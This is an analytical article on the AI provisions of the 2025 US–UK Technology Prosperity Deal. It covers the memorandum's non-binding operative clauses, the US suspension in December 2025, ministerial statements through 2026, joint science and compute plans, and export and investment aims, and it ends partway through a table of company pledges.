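# The AI provisions of the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal

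## What the memorandum is and whether it is in effect

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the United States and United Kingdom governments intend to do together. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology and some supporting fields. The US suspended work on it in December 2025, and by late 2026 the two governments had revived only part of that work.

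The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, has four subject headings: AI, civil nuclear energy, quantum technology, and "Foundations for Frontier Innovation", a mixed group that runs from research security to 6G mobile networks. Under the AI heading are eight bullet points, the focus areas. Shortened, they are:

- joint research programmes between the two countries' science agencies, in fields such as biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion energy
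- faster use of AI in science, through automated laboratories and cooperation on compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models)
- a partnership on AI for space between NASA and the UK Space Agency
- "pro-innovation" AI policy, and support for the adoption of American and British AI
- exports of the "full stack" of chips, data centers and models
- secure AI infrastructure and AI hardware
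- workforce skills
- closer work between the two government bodies that test advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described the US as "exporting its world-class tech stack" through the deal (White House, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, 2025). Three months later, he set out the American terms for restarting it.

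### The operating clauses

Under Section III, the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on an end date. They can amend the text by joint written decision. Their existing agreements, such as the 2024 agreement between their AI safety institutes, continue unchanged. When an MP asked about the deal's legal status in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called it "a political and policy-level understanding". Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) republishes the exchange from the parliamentary record.

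Section IV contains the only two deadlines that bear on the AI provisions. Within six months, the governments intend to convene a working group of ministers, which would set priorities and oversee the joint projects. Within twelve months, and every year after that, they intend to hold formal talks to assess progress and choose the next round of programmes. Both periods run from the day the memorandum becomes "operative", not from the signing. Under Section III, it "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal.

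That deal, also non-binding, is a US–UK trade arrangement. Trump and Starmer announced its general terms in May 2025, a month after Trump imposed new tariffs on most trading partners. The two governments agreed to lower some tariffs immediately and to negotiate over other tariffs, technical standards, farm trade and digital trade. The future of the AI provisions therefore depends on talks about beef, steel and other trade issues.

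The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or assign anyone to decide whether it has been made. The two sides had arguably met the condition before the leaders signed. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, reports in *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026) that by the end of June 2025 the US had cut its tariff on the first 100,000 British cars each year from 25% to 10% and ended tariffs on some aerospace products. Britain had opened duty-free quotas for American beef and ethanol. But the condition is arguably still unmet. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that British steel and aluminium still faced a 25% tariff, with no date for the promised quota. In February 2026 Lord Stockwood, a British minister, still referred to the "final deal" as something to come, in an answer available on Parallel Parliament.

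Lentini and Adam (2026), in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, graded the trade arrangement commitment by commitment for BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic business association. They judged that the governments had mostly or fully delivered on medicines, aerospace and beef, but had delivered little or nothing on steel, aluminium and most of the non-tariff commitments. This mixed record makes either reading of the clause defensible, which in practice leaves the decision to whichever government is less satisfied.

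Neither government has publicly said that the memorandum has become operative. In October 2025 an MP asked how DSIT was monitoring delivery, and Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2025), that the working group was due within six months of the memorandum "becoming operative". He did not say when that was or would be. Three weeks later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said officials were working "towards convening" the group. None of the ministerial answers from 2026 includes an operative date either.

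Some commentators missed the condition. The trade publication Verdict reported that the working group would meet "within six months", although it kept the condition for the yearly reviews. The CBI, the British employers' federation, gave "by April 2026", which only makes sense counting from roughly the date of signature. Counted from the signing, the working group would have been due by 18 March 2026 and the first review by 18 September 2026. Both dates passed without an announcement of either, but the governments have not missed a deadline, because under the actual wording none has begun to run.

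### Telling concrete provisions from aspirational ones

Since nothing in the memorandum is enforceable, legal force is no help in sorting its serious provisions from its decorative ones. Detail is more useful. A concrete commitment identifies a body that will act, an output, a date, some resources, and a way for an outsider to check the result. An aspirational one has only a direction. Most provisions fall somewhere between, and it helps to see which of the five elements each one has. Here are two of the AI focus areas beside two items from the nuclear heading:

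| Provision | Body | Output | Date | Resources | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: joint research programmes | Science agencies, by name | Programmes, models and datasets, with no particular one specified | None | Joint funding and compute, with no amounts | None |
| AI: full-stack exports | None | None | None | None | None |
| Nuclear: reactor licensing | Three regulators, by name | Design reviews and site licences | Two years for a design review, one year for a site licence | None | Time each review |
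| Nuclear: Russian fuel | The two governments | Full independence from Russian nuclear fuel | End of 2028 | None | Look at fuel purchases |

The AI text contains no dates or numbers. Under the nuclear heading, the governments aim for regulators to finish reactor design reviews within two years and for both countries to stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. These are only intentions and have no funding attached, but in January 2029 anyone will be able to check whether American and British reactors still run on Russian fuel. It is hard to think of an equivalent check for "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The quantum commitments are easier to check than the AI ones but harder than the nuclear ones. They have no dates, but they include a benchmarking taskforce, a "Quantum Code Challenge" and an industry exchange programme, and anyone will be able to see whether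 these have been set up.

The speed at which AI changes seems a weak reason for leaving fixed targets out of much of the list. The governments could have set a date for a first exchange of staff between CAISI and AISI, or an amount for a first round of joint grants, without predicting anything about the technology.

A better defence is that the detail was supposed to come later. The working group was meant to set priorities and oversee the joint projects, so the AI text could be an agenda for ministers to fill in. But that makes the AI provisions depend more heavily on the operative clause than the nuclear ones do. Without a working group, a regulator can still work towards the nuclear targets, while the AI focus areas have no targets until somebody sets them.

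### The suspension of December 2025

The New York Times first reported in mid-December 2025 that the US had stopped implementing the deal, and British officials confirmed this on 16 December, according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain*. Kratsios said in a statement on X the same day that the UK had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*, which drew on AFP.

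The statement opened with "In line with Section III", as quoted in News Central TV's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*. Section III sets a condition for the memorandum to start and a rule for how a government leaves, but has no provision for a pause. Kratsios did not announce an exit, so he was presumably relying on the starting condition. On that reading, the memorandum had never become operative and the US was declining to let it. The word "resume" suggests otherwise, since it implies that something was already running. Both are probably true in a loose sense: officials had begun preparing joint work before the formal condition was satisfied, and the US told its side to stop. Neither government has explained this. In practice, the US could halt everything overnight, without 180 days' notice.

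Kratsios's public statement was about trade talks in general, but officials described specific grievances to newspapers, whose accounts differ slightly. According to Reuters, The New York Times listed Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food imports. The Financial Times, in AFP's summary, stressed non-tariff barriers, meaning British rules on food and industrial goods. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported that officials were suggesting the US was using the technology deal as leverage in the trade negotiations. It also cited a BBC report that the investments American companies had pledged alongside the deal were probably unaffected.

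None of these complaints concerns the AI provisions, and nobody on the American side is on record as objecting to the research programmes or to the work between CAISI and AISI. The complaints were also old. The digital services tax dates from 2020 and takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services, with more than £25 million of that from British users. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, recalled that the first Trump administration threatened tariffs over the tax as soon as Britain announced it. American trade officials called it "discriminatory" and "unjustified" when they announced the Economic Prosperity Deal in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US signed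 the memorandum four months later with the tax still in place.

The timing is also odd because the US suspended the technology deal about two weeks after the two governments reached an agreement in principle on medicines on 1 December. Lentini and Adam regard that agreement as the clearest breakthrough under the trade arrangement. It did not satisfy the Americans, and the issues they still cared about were apparently the ones on which Britain had refused to move.

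The British response was mild. Starmer's spokesman would not discuss "live negotiations" in detail and said it was "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first. Ministers insisted they would not bargain away digital regulation or the tax. Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary, had been in Washington the week before, and his office said both sides would continue negotiating in January.

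### What ministers said in 2026

On 19 January 2026, an MP asked in a written question whether the deal had "been suspended". Narayan did not answer yes or no in his reply of 27 January, but wrote that the government looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership as quickly as we can", which implies that work had stopped. Baroness Lloyd of Effra used nearly the same words in the House of Lords on 24 February and added that there were "regular discussions" with the US about the deal. Parallel Parliament reproduces both answers.

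A written question of 20 February asked whether the governments had set a date for further formal negotiations. Narayan replied on 26 February but gave no date. According to his answer on Parallel Parliament, the discussions included "future governance and delivery timelines" for the joint projects, so five months after the signing the governments were still discussing who would run the projects and when they would be delivered. The Financial Times had reported on 25 February that talks had restarted, with a focus on nuclear projects. The Congressional Research Service also described the resumption as one of civil nuclear cooperation and did not mention AI in connection with it.

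The question in April was whether there had been progress on setting up the working group and who would sit on it. Narayan's answer of 22 April, again on Parallel Parliament, repeated the phrase about governance and timelines and mentioned a recent London meeting on quantum technology, but did not mention the working group. In May, Lentini and Adam called the technology deal "currently paused", with most strands of work idle for months and only limited re-engagement on civil nuclear energy.

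An MP asked again, and the reply of 5 June, in the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), was that Britain continued to have "ministerial-level discussions" with the US, including on the deal's joint initiatives. That wording is close to the memorandum's "Ministerial-Level Working Group", but discussions between ministers are not a working group, and the reply again named no members and gave no date. Over these months the word "resuming" disappeared from the replies, which may mean that some of the work had quietly restarted, or may only reflect a more comfortable choice of words.

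On the day of that last answer, Kyle was in Brussels, suggesting that Britain and the EU sign a similar technology deal. Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that Kyle said the American deal had led to £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity. Whatever that figure counts, it is weak evidence that the memorandum was in effect, because companies can sign contracts whether or not two governments have convened a working group.

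### The tariff threat and the change of government

The tax dispute worsened on 26 June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on European countries that impose digital services taxes. The South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026) described the threat as part of a wider push against foreign taxes and rules for American technology firms. The Congressional Research Service noted that Trump's post did not single out the UK and concerned taxes that countries were about to introduce, whereas Britain's was six years old. But Trump also wrote that the tariff would override existing trade deals, signed or not. If he applied it to Britain, it would override the Economic Prosperity Deal, and the memorandum's condition for becoming operative would not be met.

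Starmer had announced his resignation four days earlier, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported that, days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms. In August, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that Britain had signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax after the administration warned that its tariff threat was "not a bluff".

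The concession was limited. Kirkwood, citing Politico, explained that Britain was willing to discuss the tax but meant to replace it with "a global solution" once one existed. The obvious candidate is the 2021 international tax agreement, under which countries would drop their digital services taxes in return for new rules on where large multinationals pay tax. The current US administration has withdrawn its support for that agreement, which makes Britain's condition for giving up the tax harder to meet.

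A further obstacle appeared in September, when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that Britain's alignment with EU rules was complicating efforts to expand the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026).

Some cooperation went ahead anyway, through separate agreements. On 14 September the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and a joint statement on regulating fusion. The memorandum includes both subjects. Nine days later Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership on AI and autonomy between the two defence ministries, neither of which has a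 role in the memorandum's AI text. The two governments can evidently still agree on AI projects without the memorandum being in effect.

Kirkwood judged on 27 October that the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table" but that its revival was partial, with talks on the tax and online safety still stalled. By early December 2026 neither government had announced an operative date, a working group or a first review.

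### The end of DSIT

Britain has also abolished the department that was supposed to deliver the AI provisions, DSIT, which Burnham broke up in July 2026. In November 2025 Narayan had named DSIT and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero as jointly responsible for the deal, with their secretaries of state in the lead. According to the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Science and innovation went to the business and trade department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The fact sheet has no entry for the Technology Prosperity Deal.

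The nuclear provisions kept their British lead department because the energy department still exists, but the AI provisions lost theirs. Judging by where DSIT's functions went, the research programmes seem to belong with the business department and the partnership with CAISI with the Cabinet Office. The memorandum still names DSIT as a partner in the joint research programmes and in an "updated DSIT-DOE partnership" with the US Department of Energy.

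The change might help in one respect, because the ministry that negotiates the Economic Prosperity Deal is now also responsible for science. The same secretary of state therefore has a stake in both the trade talks and the research that depends on them. However, other departments handle the two digital disputes. Online safety went to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the Treasury is responsible for the digital services tax.

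## Joint science: research programmes, computing and data

The first three focus areas are about science, and they name more organisations than the other five combined. For the flagship research programmes, the text published by the White House lists four American agencies and two British ones. The US Department of Energy runs national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research in most fields except medicine, which the National Institutes of Health funds. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, founded in 2022, backs riskier medical projects. The British agencies are the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), since abolished, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. UKRI accounted for £9.7 billion of the £15.5 billion that DSIT and its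 agencies spent in 2025–26, according to the department's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

The agencies would jointly develop models and datasets for biotechnology, fusion energy and precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and other characteristics. The medical work would include cancer and "rare and chronic diseases". The US named two health agencies to take part and the UK named none, although the National Health Service holds patient records that a model of a rare disease would probably need. The work could still go ahead, because UKRI funds medical research and "other relevant departments" may join.

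### What the White House announced

The White House press release issued on the day of the signing describes a firmer commitment than the memorandum the leaders signed. According to the release, the deal "establishes" a flagship AI for Science research programme. In the memorandum, the governments "intend to collaborate", and this collaboration is "intended to include" establishing programmes, in the plural. The memorandum gives no budget, director or opening date for any of them. The release also omits the shared computing and the work on space.

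More detailed plans may exist. In *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an earlier analysis for BritishAmerican Business, Lentini and Adam (2025) wrote that they had heard the two governments exchanged "implementation guides" internally, and urged the governments to publish the guides. They thought nobody could judge the value of the flagship programmes until those programmes had "true deliverables".

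They also doubted how much was new. NSF and UKRI signed an agreement in 2023 that lets American and British researchers apply together for grants in engineering, the physical sciences, computer science and quantum technologies. A British computer scientist with an American partner therefore gains little from the memorandum's "joint funding opportunities". The medical programmes could add more, because the 2023 agreement does not involve the American health agencies. The plan to offer computing time along with grants could also add more.

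The clearest early sign of funding was in quantum technology. Lentini and Adam listed an NSF–UKRI call, which they described as part of the deal, offering up to $500,000 to American researchers who work with British quantum research hubs. The sum is small, but it is more than any of the AI focus areas specifies. In September 2025, the month of the signing, the same two funders also put $10 million into eight joint projects on quantum information in chemistry. Choosing projects takes months, so the funders must have started well before the signing, evidently without needing the memorandum.

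### Sharing computing time

Under the memorandum, joint programmes would get computing power through "existing peered processes", using resources such as the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource. Both exist because few universities can afford the hardware to train large models. The US National Science Foundation launched the American resource as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing time, data and models from federal agencies and technology companies, and researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply to use it.

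The British resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which represent £300 million of investment. The government has committed £1 billion to expand its capacity twentyfold. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), published two months after the memorandum, sets out three ways for scientists to get time on it. It measures them in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The last column converts each allocation into processors running without a break:

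| Route | Intended for | Allocation | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers who want to apply AI in their work | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months | 4 or 5 processors |
| Research call | Ambitious projects in five priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU hours over six months | About 45 to 230 processors |
| "System takeover" | The government's own AI-for-science missions, starting with drug development | Up to 1,400,000 GPU hours over two weeks | About 4,200 processors |

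Even the smallest allocation, 10,000 GPU hours, can support useful research. A team at Oxford used that amount to work on cancer vaccines, a subject close to the memorandum's medical theme, but the project used only the British computing resource.

"Peered" probably refers to peer review, in which other scientists judge the applications, though it can also describe two networks that exchange traffic directly. The word "existing" matters more because it implies that each country would keep its own procedure. A joint team might then need approval from two sets of reviewers with different deadlines. The 2023 agreement on grants avoids that problem by letting one funder review a joint proposal for both. The memorandum has no equivalent for compute, and it does not say whether either country would open its machines to applicants from the other.

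None of the three British routes is specifically for joint teams. The priority fields include medical research, fusion and engineering biology, so a British scientist with American partners could presumably apply in the ordinary way. It is unclear whether any team has received time on both countries' resources under this provision.

DSIT was more specific about its work with Europe. According to a UK government press release, it set aside up to £3.9 million to match-fund British teams in three open calls from EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. The amount is far smaller than the £1 billion expansion, but scientists can tell from the release where to apply. The memorandum's compute provision names two resources and a rough procedure, but gives no amount, date or eligibility rule.

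### Automated laboratories and the DSIT–Energy partnership

The second focus area overlaps with the first but adds automated laboratories and an "updated" partnership between DSIT and the US Department of Energy.

In an automated laboratory, software picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result feeds into the next choice. The UK government strategy cites a mobile robot chemist at the University of Liverpool, which ran 688 experiments in eight days and discovered a new catalyst without human intervention. The strategy also promises an open call for teams that want to build or expand such laboratories in the UK, but it includes no American role. The memorandum's wording would allow the two countries to share laboratories, build them together or merely compare designs.

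The partnership to be updated is probably the one in the *Statement of Intent between the Department of Energy of the United States* and DSIT, which concerns high-performance computing. The US department files it under data sharing, information exchange and technical assistance. Andrew Griffith, then the British science minister, signed it with Asmeret Asefaw Berhe, then director of the US department's Office of Science. Their terms overlapped only from November 2023 to March 2024, so they must have signed it in those months.

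The memorandum refers to DSIT and to "compute collaboration", which fits the later document better than the other candidate, an earlier agreement between the US Department of Energy and DSIT's predecessor, the business and energy department. The earlier *Implementing Arrangement between the Department of Energy of the United States* and that department provides for joint research in energy and the physical sciences. It dates from the first Trump administration and is also still active.

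An update to the partnership would at least be easy to check, since it would presumably be a new signed statement. However, the text does not say what the update would change, and a successor to DSIT would now have to sign it.

### AI for space

Under the third focus area, NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space applications and exploration, "such as lunar and Martian foundational models". A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. One trained on images and measurements of the Moon might help to map craters or choose landing sites. The idea is realistic, since NASA and IBM had already released foundation models for satellite images of Earth and for observations of the Sun.

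Lentini and Adam were more positive about this focus area than about the flagship programmes. The two agencies had long shared missions and instruments, and the memorandum gave their cooperation on AI a formal basis for the first time. Lentini and Adam also pointed to 23 international projects, some using AI, that the UK Space Agency announced in October 2025, but they did not attribute these to the deal.

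This is arguably the most concrete of the three, because it names two bodies, NASA and the UK Space Agency, and anyone could check whether they had released a joint model of the Moon. But it has no date or funding. The government merged the UK Space Agency into DSIT on 1 April 2026, less than four months before breaking up DSIT itself.

### New datasets, but no rules for moving data

The memorandum's support for "the creation of new scientific data sets" may be its most useful scientific idea. The UK government strategy illustrates the value of such data with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists around the world had been depositing protein structures in a standard format since 1971. By 2020 it held 172,816 structures. Few other fields have a comparable collection, and two countries with large research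 budgets could build one faster than either could alone.

The strategy cites the Technology Prosperity Deal on this point as an example of the value of international collaboration, but it names no joint dataset. The actions it then lists are domestic and include a call for dataset proposals and a central collection of materials data. It also mentions OpenBind, a consortium producing data on how drug molecules attach to proteins, but the government gave OpenBind its seed funding in June 2025, before the memorandum.

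The memorandum does not cover data governance or data transfers between the two countries. Lentini and Adam considered this a serious omission and warned that it would make several of the other commitments harder to carry out. They wanted the ministerial working group to address common data rules and strengthen the US–UK Data Bridge.

British law limits when organisations can send personal data to countries with weaker protections. The Data Bridge lets them send it to American companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules, without negotiating separate safeguards for each transfer. The two governments announced it in 2023 as part of the Atlantic Declaration, an agreement on economic cooperation, and it took effect that October. Only companies under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can sign up, which excludes federal agencies such as the National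 Institutes of Health, and most universities.

The Data Bridge covers only personal data, so it has no bearing on measurements from a fusion experiment or pictures of Mars. It matters more for patient records, especially for rare diseases, where there may be so few patients that removing names does not hide who they are. But a cancer project between a British university and an American one would normally need its own legal agreement even with the Data Bridge, so strengthening the bridge would mostly help companies, and common rules for research data would help scientists more.

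Alternatively, the records could stay where they are, and approved researchers could analyse them remotely. The UK government plans to explore this for health data on the UK AI Research Resource, with partners such as UK Biobank, a large collection of volunteers' genetic and medical information. Access from the US would still need rules, because British law can treat remote access as a transfer.

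The memorandum does leave existing agreements such as the Data Bridge unchanged, and digital trade is already on the agenda of the Economic Prosperity Deal. But this means a practical need of the medical programmes is left to trade talks that have stalled over other issues.

### AI in the 6G, quantum and fusion provisions

AI also appears in three places outside the AI heading. One is the 6G section, where the governments intend to support joint research on technologies "such as software for AI-enabled 6G". On the day of the signing, NTIA (2025), the US telecommunications agency, announced a separate memorandum with DSIT to carry out this work through laboratories, companies and universities. The announcement repeats the phrase about AI software almost word for word and adds no project or budget, but none of the three science focus areas received a comparable agreement that day.

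Under quantum technology, the governments plan to use AI and high-performance computing to develop quantum algorithms. Under nuclear energy, they plan to coordinate fusion research, experimental facilities and data, "including through AI". Fusion is also a subject for the flagship programmes, and it has had the most visible follow-through.

### The fusion partnership of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) signed a declaration of intent to "explore linking" their computing platforms. UKAEA's platform is SUNRISE, a £45 million supercomputer for fusion research. Scientists will use it to study problems including plasma turbulence, materials and the breeding of tritium fuel, according to a UK government press release. Princeton's platform, STELLAR-AI, cost $13 million,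 according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026).

The scientific case for the link is good. Each laboratory has a spherical tokamak, a compact machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion. UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) explains that a model trained on data from a single machine often predicts poorly on others. The two tokamaks, MAST Upgrade in Oxfordshire and NSTX-U in New Jersey, have similar designs, so researchers could train the same models on results from both, use simulations to fill the gaps, and run each model on whichever computer suited it better. The laboratories have discussed building digital twins, software copies of the machines for testing changes before trying them on the real ones. Their long-term goal is a shared foundation model for spherical tokamaks.

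This is very close to what the first focus area describes, with named laboratories, joint models, shared data and compute on both sides. It is also much more concrete than the memorandum because the two governments have already put money into the computers. The declaration is still tentative, however. UKAEA's headline describes the machines as "to be linked", but the signed text commits the laboratories only to exploring a link, and the announcement gives no date for a connection or a first joint model.

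The laboratories trace the partnership to other agreements, not to the Technology Prosperity Deal. UKAEA presents the declaration as building on a memorandum of understanding it signed with Princeton in June 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the memorandum covers staff exchanges, access to research facilities and advanced computing. UKAEA's *US-UK fusion agreement builds on King’s Address to Congress* links the June agreement to King Charles's speech in Washington that April.

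The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero came closest to crediting the Technology Prosperity Deal when it connected the September summit to the "golden age" nuclear deal between the two countries. It presumably meant the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, which the governments announced a few days before they signed the memorandum. Lentini and Adam count that partnership among the few concrete announcements to come out of the Technology Prosperity Deal, so the summit may be indirectly connected to the Technology Prosperity Deal.

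The Department of Energy developed the American computer, STELLAR-AI, under the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up the use of AI in science, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026). Britain published its strategy on AI for science the same month, with up to £137 million in funding. Both governments were paying for the work they had described in the memorandum, but mostly through national programmes.

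The two laboratories had also worked together for years. In November 2023 the UK government's *Joint statement between the UK and the US on a strategic partnership* (2023) announced a partnership between the American and British energy departments to bring fusion power to market. World Nuclear News' *UK and USA team up on fusion development* described fellowships that already existed between UKAEA and Princeton, and joint research on the British tokamak. A year later the two departments and the company Tokamak Energy agreed to split the cost of a £40.5 million project. The memorandum may have encouraged officials to approve the supercomputing link, but the laboratories would probably have pursued it anyway.

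## Infrastructure, exports and AI policy

Focus areas four to seven, which cover AI policy and adoption, exports, infrastructure and hardware, and the workforce, are aspirational rather than concrete. The governments do not name an agency, a project, a date or a sum of money in any of them, and they describe their plans with the verbs "advancing", "promoting", "exploring" and "developing".

The AI provisions got more attention than any other part of the deal because technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, much of it for data centres. The memorandum does not mention that money.

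### "Pro-innovation" policy and adoption

The memorandum does not define "pro-innovation". Its preamble describes both countries as already having "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes", which the governments also intend to advance under the fourth focus area.

Observers disagree about whether Britain's AI policy favours innovation. Lentini and Adam thought the two countries had reversed positions, with the US moving from an emphasis on safety under Joe Biden to a light touch under Trump, and Britain moving from Rishi Sunak's "pro-innovation" approach of 2023 to a more cautious one under Starmer. Some members of their business association feared that British policy would stifle innovation. Kirkwood, by contrast, described Starmer's government as eager to "mainline" AI into the country, and noted accusations that it had put regulation at risk to look friendly to business.

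The two governments disagree partly about which rules are compatible with a "pro-innovation" policy. Starmer courted AI companies, but in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* he also rejected removing the "guardrails" and threatened a new law if companies did not stop children from sending and receiving nude images on their phones. He evidently saw no conflict between these positions, but American officials, who object to Britain's online safety rules, do. The vagueness of "pro-innovation" probably made the deal easy for both sides to sign, but it gives officials nothing specific to implement.

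The same focus area covers support for adopting American and British AI. American AI is spreading in Britain anyway, partly through agreements between the British government and individual companies. OpenAI signed one in July 2025, two months before the Technology Prosperity Deal. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* describes another, which Google DeepMind signed that December. It gives British scientists priority access to some of the company's models, and the civil service may get a version of its Gemini system. That agreement is also voluntary and commits no money, but it identifies particular models, and the company planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. The US government was not a party to the agreement, but Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called DeepMind "the perfect example of what UK-US tech collaboration can deliver".

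### Exports of the full stack

The fifth focus area is a single line about promoting American and British AI exports "to offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". It is unclear who the customers would be. The governments refer to exports to "third countries" under the nuclear heading, but not in the AI line. That line could mean a joint offer to the rest of the world, two separate offers, or sales to each other. Kratsios's remark that the US was exporting its tech stack through the deal suggests that he saw Britain as a customer.

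The US already had a much more specific export programme. On 23 July 2025, eight weeks before the signing at Chequers, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group has to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare or education, and specify its target countries and the federal help it wants. The department chooses which packages to support after consulting other agencies, including Kratsios's office. The chosen groups can seek help such as federal loans and loan guarantees. One declared aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, chiefly China.

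Compared with that programme, the memorandum's line looks like an endorsement with the words "and UK" added. The American order names a responsible department and sets a procedure and a deadline. The memorandum does not specify whether a British company could join an American group or whether British export finance would support such a group.

Few British companies could supply a whole layer of the stack. In chips, the strongest candidate is Arm, whose processor designs are used in Nvidia's Grace Blackwell series. But Nvidia designs the graphics processors that do most of the AI computation, and the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm. Nscale, a British data centre company, relies on Nvidia hardware. Google DeepMind, which develops models, is based in London but belongs to Google. The British company Cosine is planning a model called Lumen Sovereign with BAE Systems, BT and others. In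 June 2026, the UK government called it "Britain's first fully sovereign frontier AI model" in *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment*, which implies there had been none before. British firms are probably stronger in applications, such as Synthesia's video software and Wayve's self-driving software. The American order includes applications in its packages, but the memorandum's list ends with models.

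A joint offer would therefore be an American package with some British parts. The trade association techUK said in *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that British companies might find it easier to enter the American market or "co-sell", but that many details were undefined. Lentini and Adam called the export aim "commendable" but listed no earlier cooperation to build on. Neither government appears to have announced a joint package.

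Britain is not an exclusive partner either. In October 2025 the US signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea.

### Hardware and skills

Under the sixth focus area, the governments would be "exploring opportunities for collaboration" in secure AI infrastructure and hardware, which falls well short of building anything. The introduction to the AI heading goes further, with the governments intending to "collaborate closely in the build-out of powerful AI infrastructure". The memorandum does not explain "secure", which could refer to protecting models from theft, vetting suppliers or defending data centres against attack.

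Britain has since announced its own support for AI hardware. Kendall (2025) told Parliament in November that the government would be a "first customer" for British AI chips, spending up to £100 million on them for public supercomputers once they reached a performance benchmark. In June 2026 the government announced an AI Hardware Plan worth £1.1 billion, and Starmer promised to buy about £400 million of specialist chips. The American chip company AMD pledged up to £2 billion for AI in Britain the same week, but neither British announcement mentions a role for the US government.

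The seventh focus area, on the workforce, uses a stronger verb, "ensuring" that citizens benefit from AI, but gives no means of doing so. Lentini and Adam pointed out that each country already had its own training plans, and wondered what cooperation would add. Britain aims to give 7.5 million workers AI training by 2030. Starmer reported in June 2026 that 1.7 million had received it in the first year, a pace that would meet the target in late 2029. That figure measures participation but gives little indication of how much anyone learned. Vallance (2026) reported in *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* that TechFirst, a British scheme to build technology skills, had also reached more than 100,000 young people.

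The nearest thing to a transatlantic training programme came from a company, OpenAI. When it announced Stargate UK, a data centre project it later paused, it promised to bring its OpenAI Academy, which teaches people about AI, to Britain in support of the 7.5 million target.

### The £31 billion of company pledges

The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* announced the companies' pledges on 16 September 2025, two days before the leaders signed the memorandum, and presented them as a sign that the deal was "already bearing fruit". The memorandum's closest wording is in a short paragraph on investment, outside the AI heading, where the governments intend to collaborate on "securing and scaling private capital". The companies did not sign the memorandum, and neither government can use it to hold them to their pledges.

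The press release gives these amounts:

| Company | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and running costs over four years |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations |
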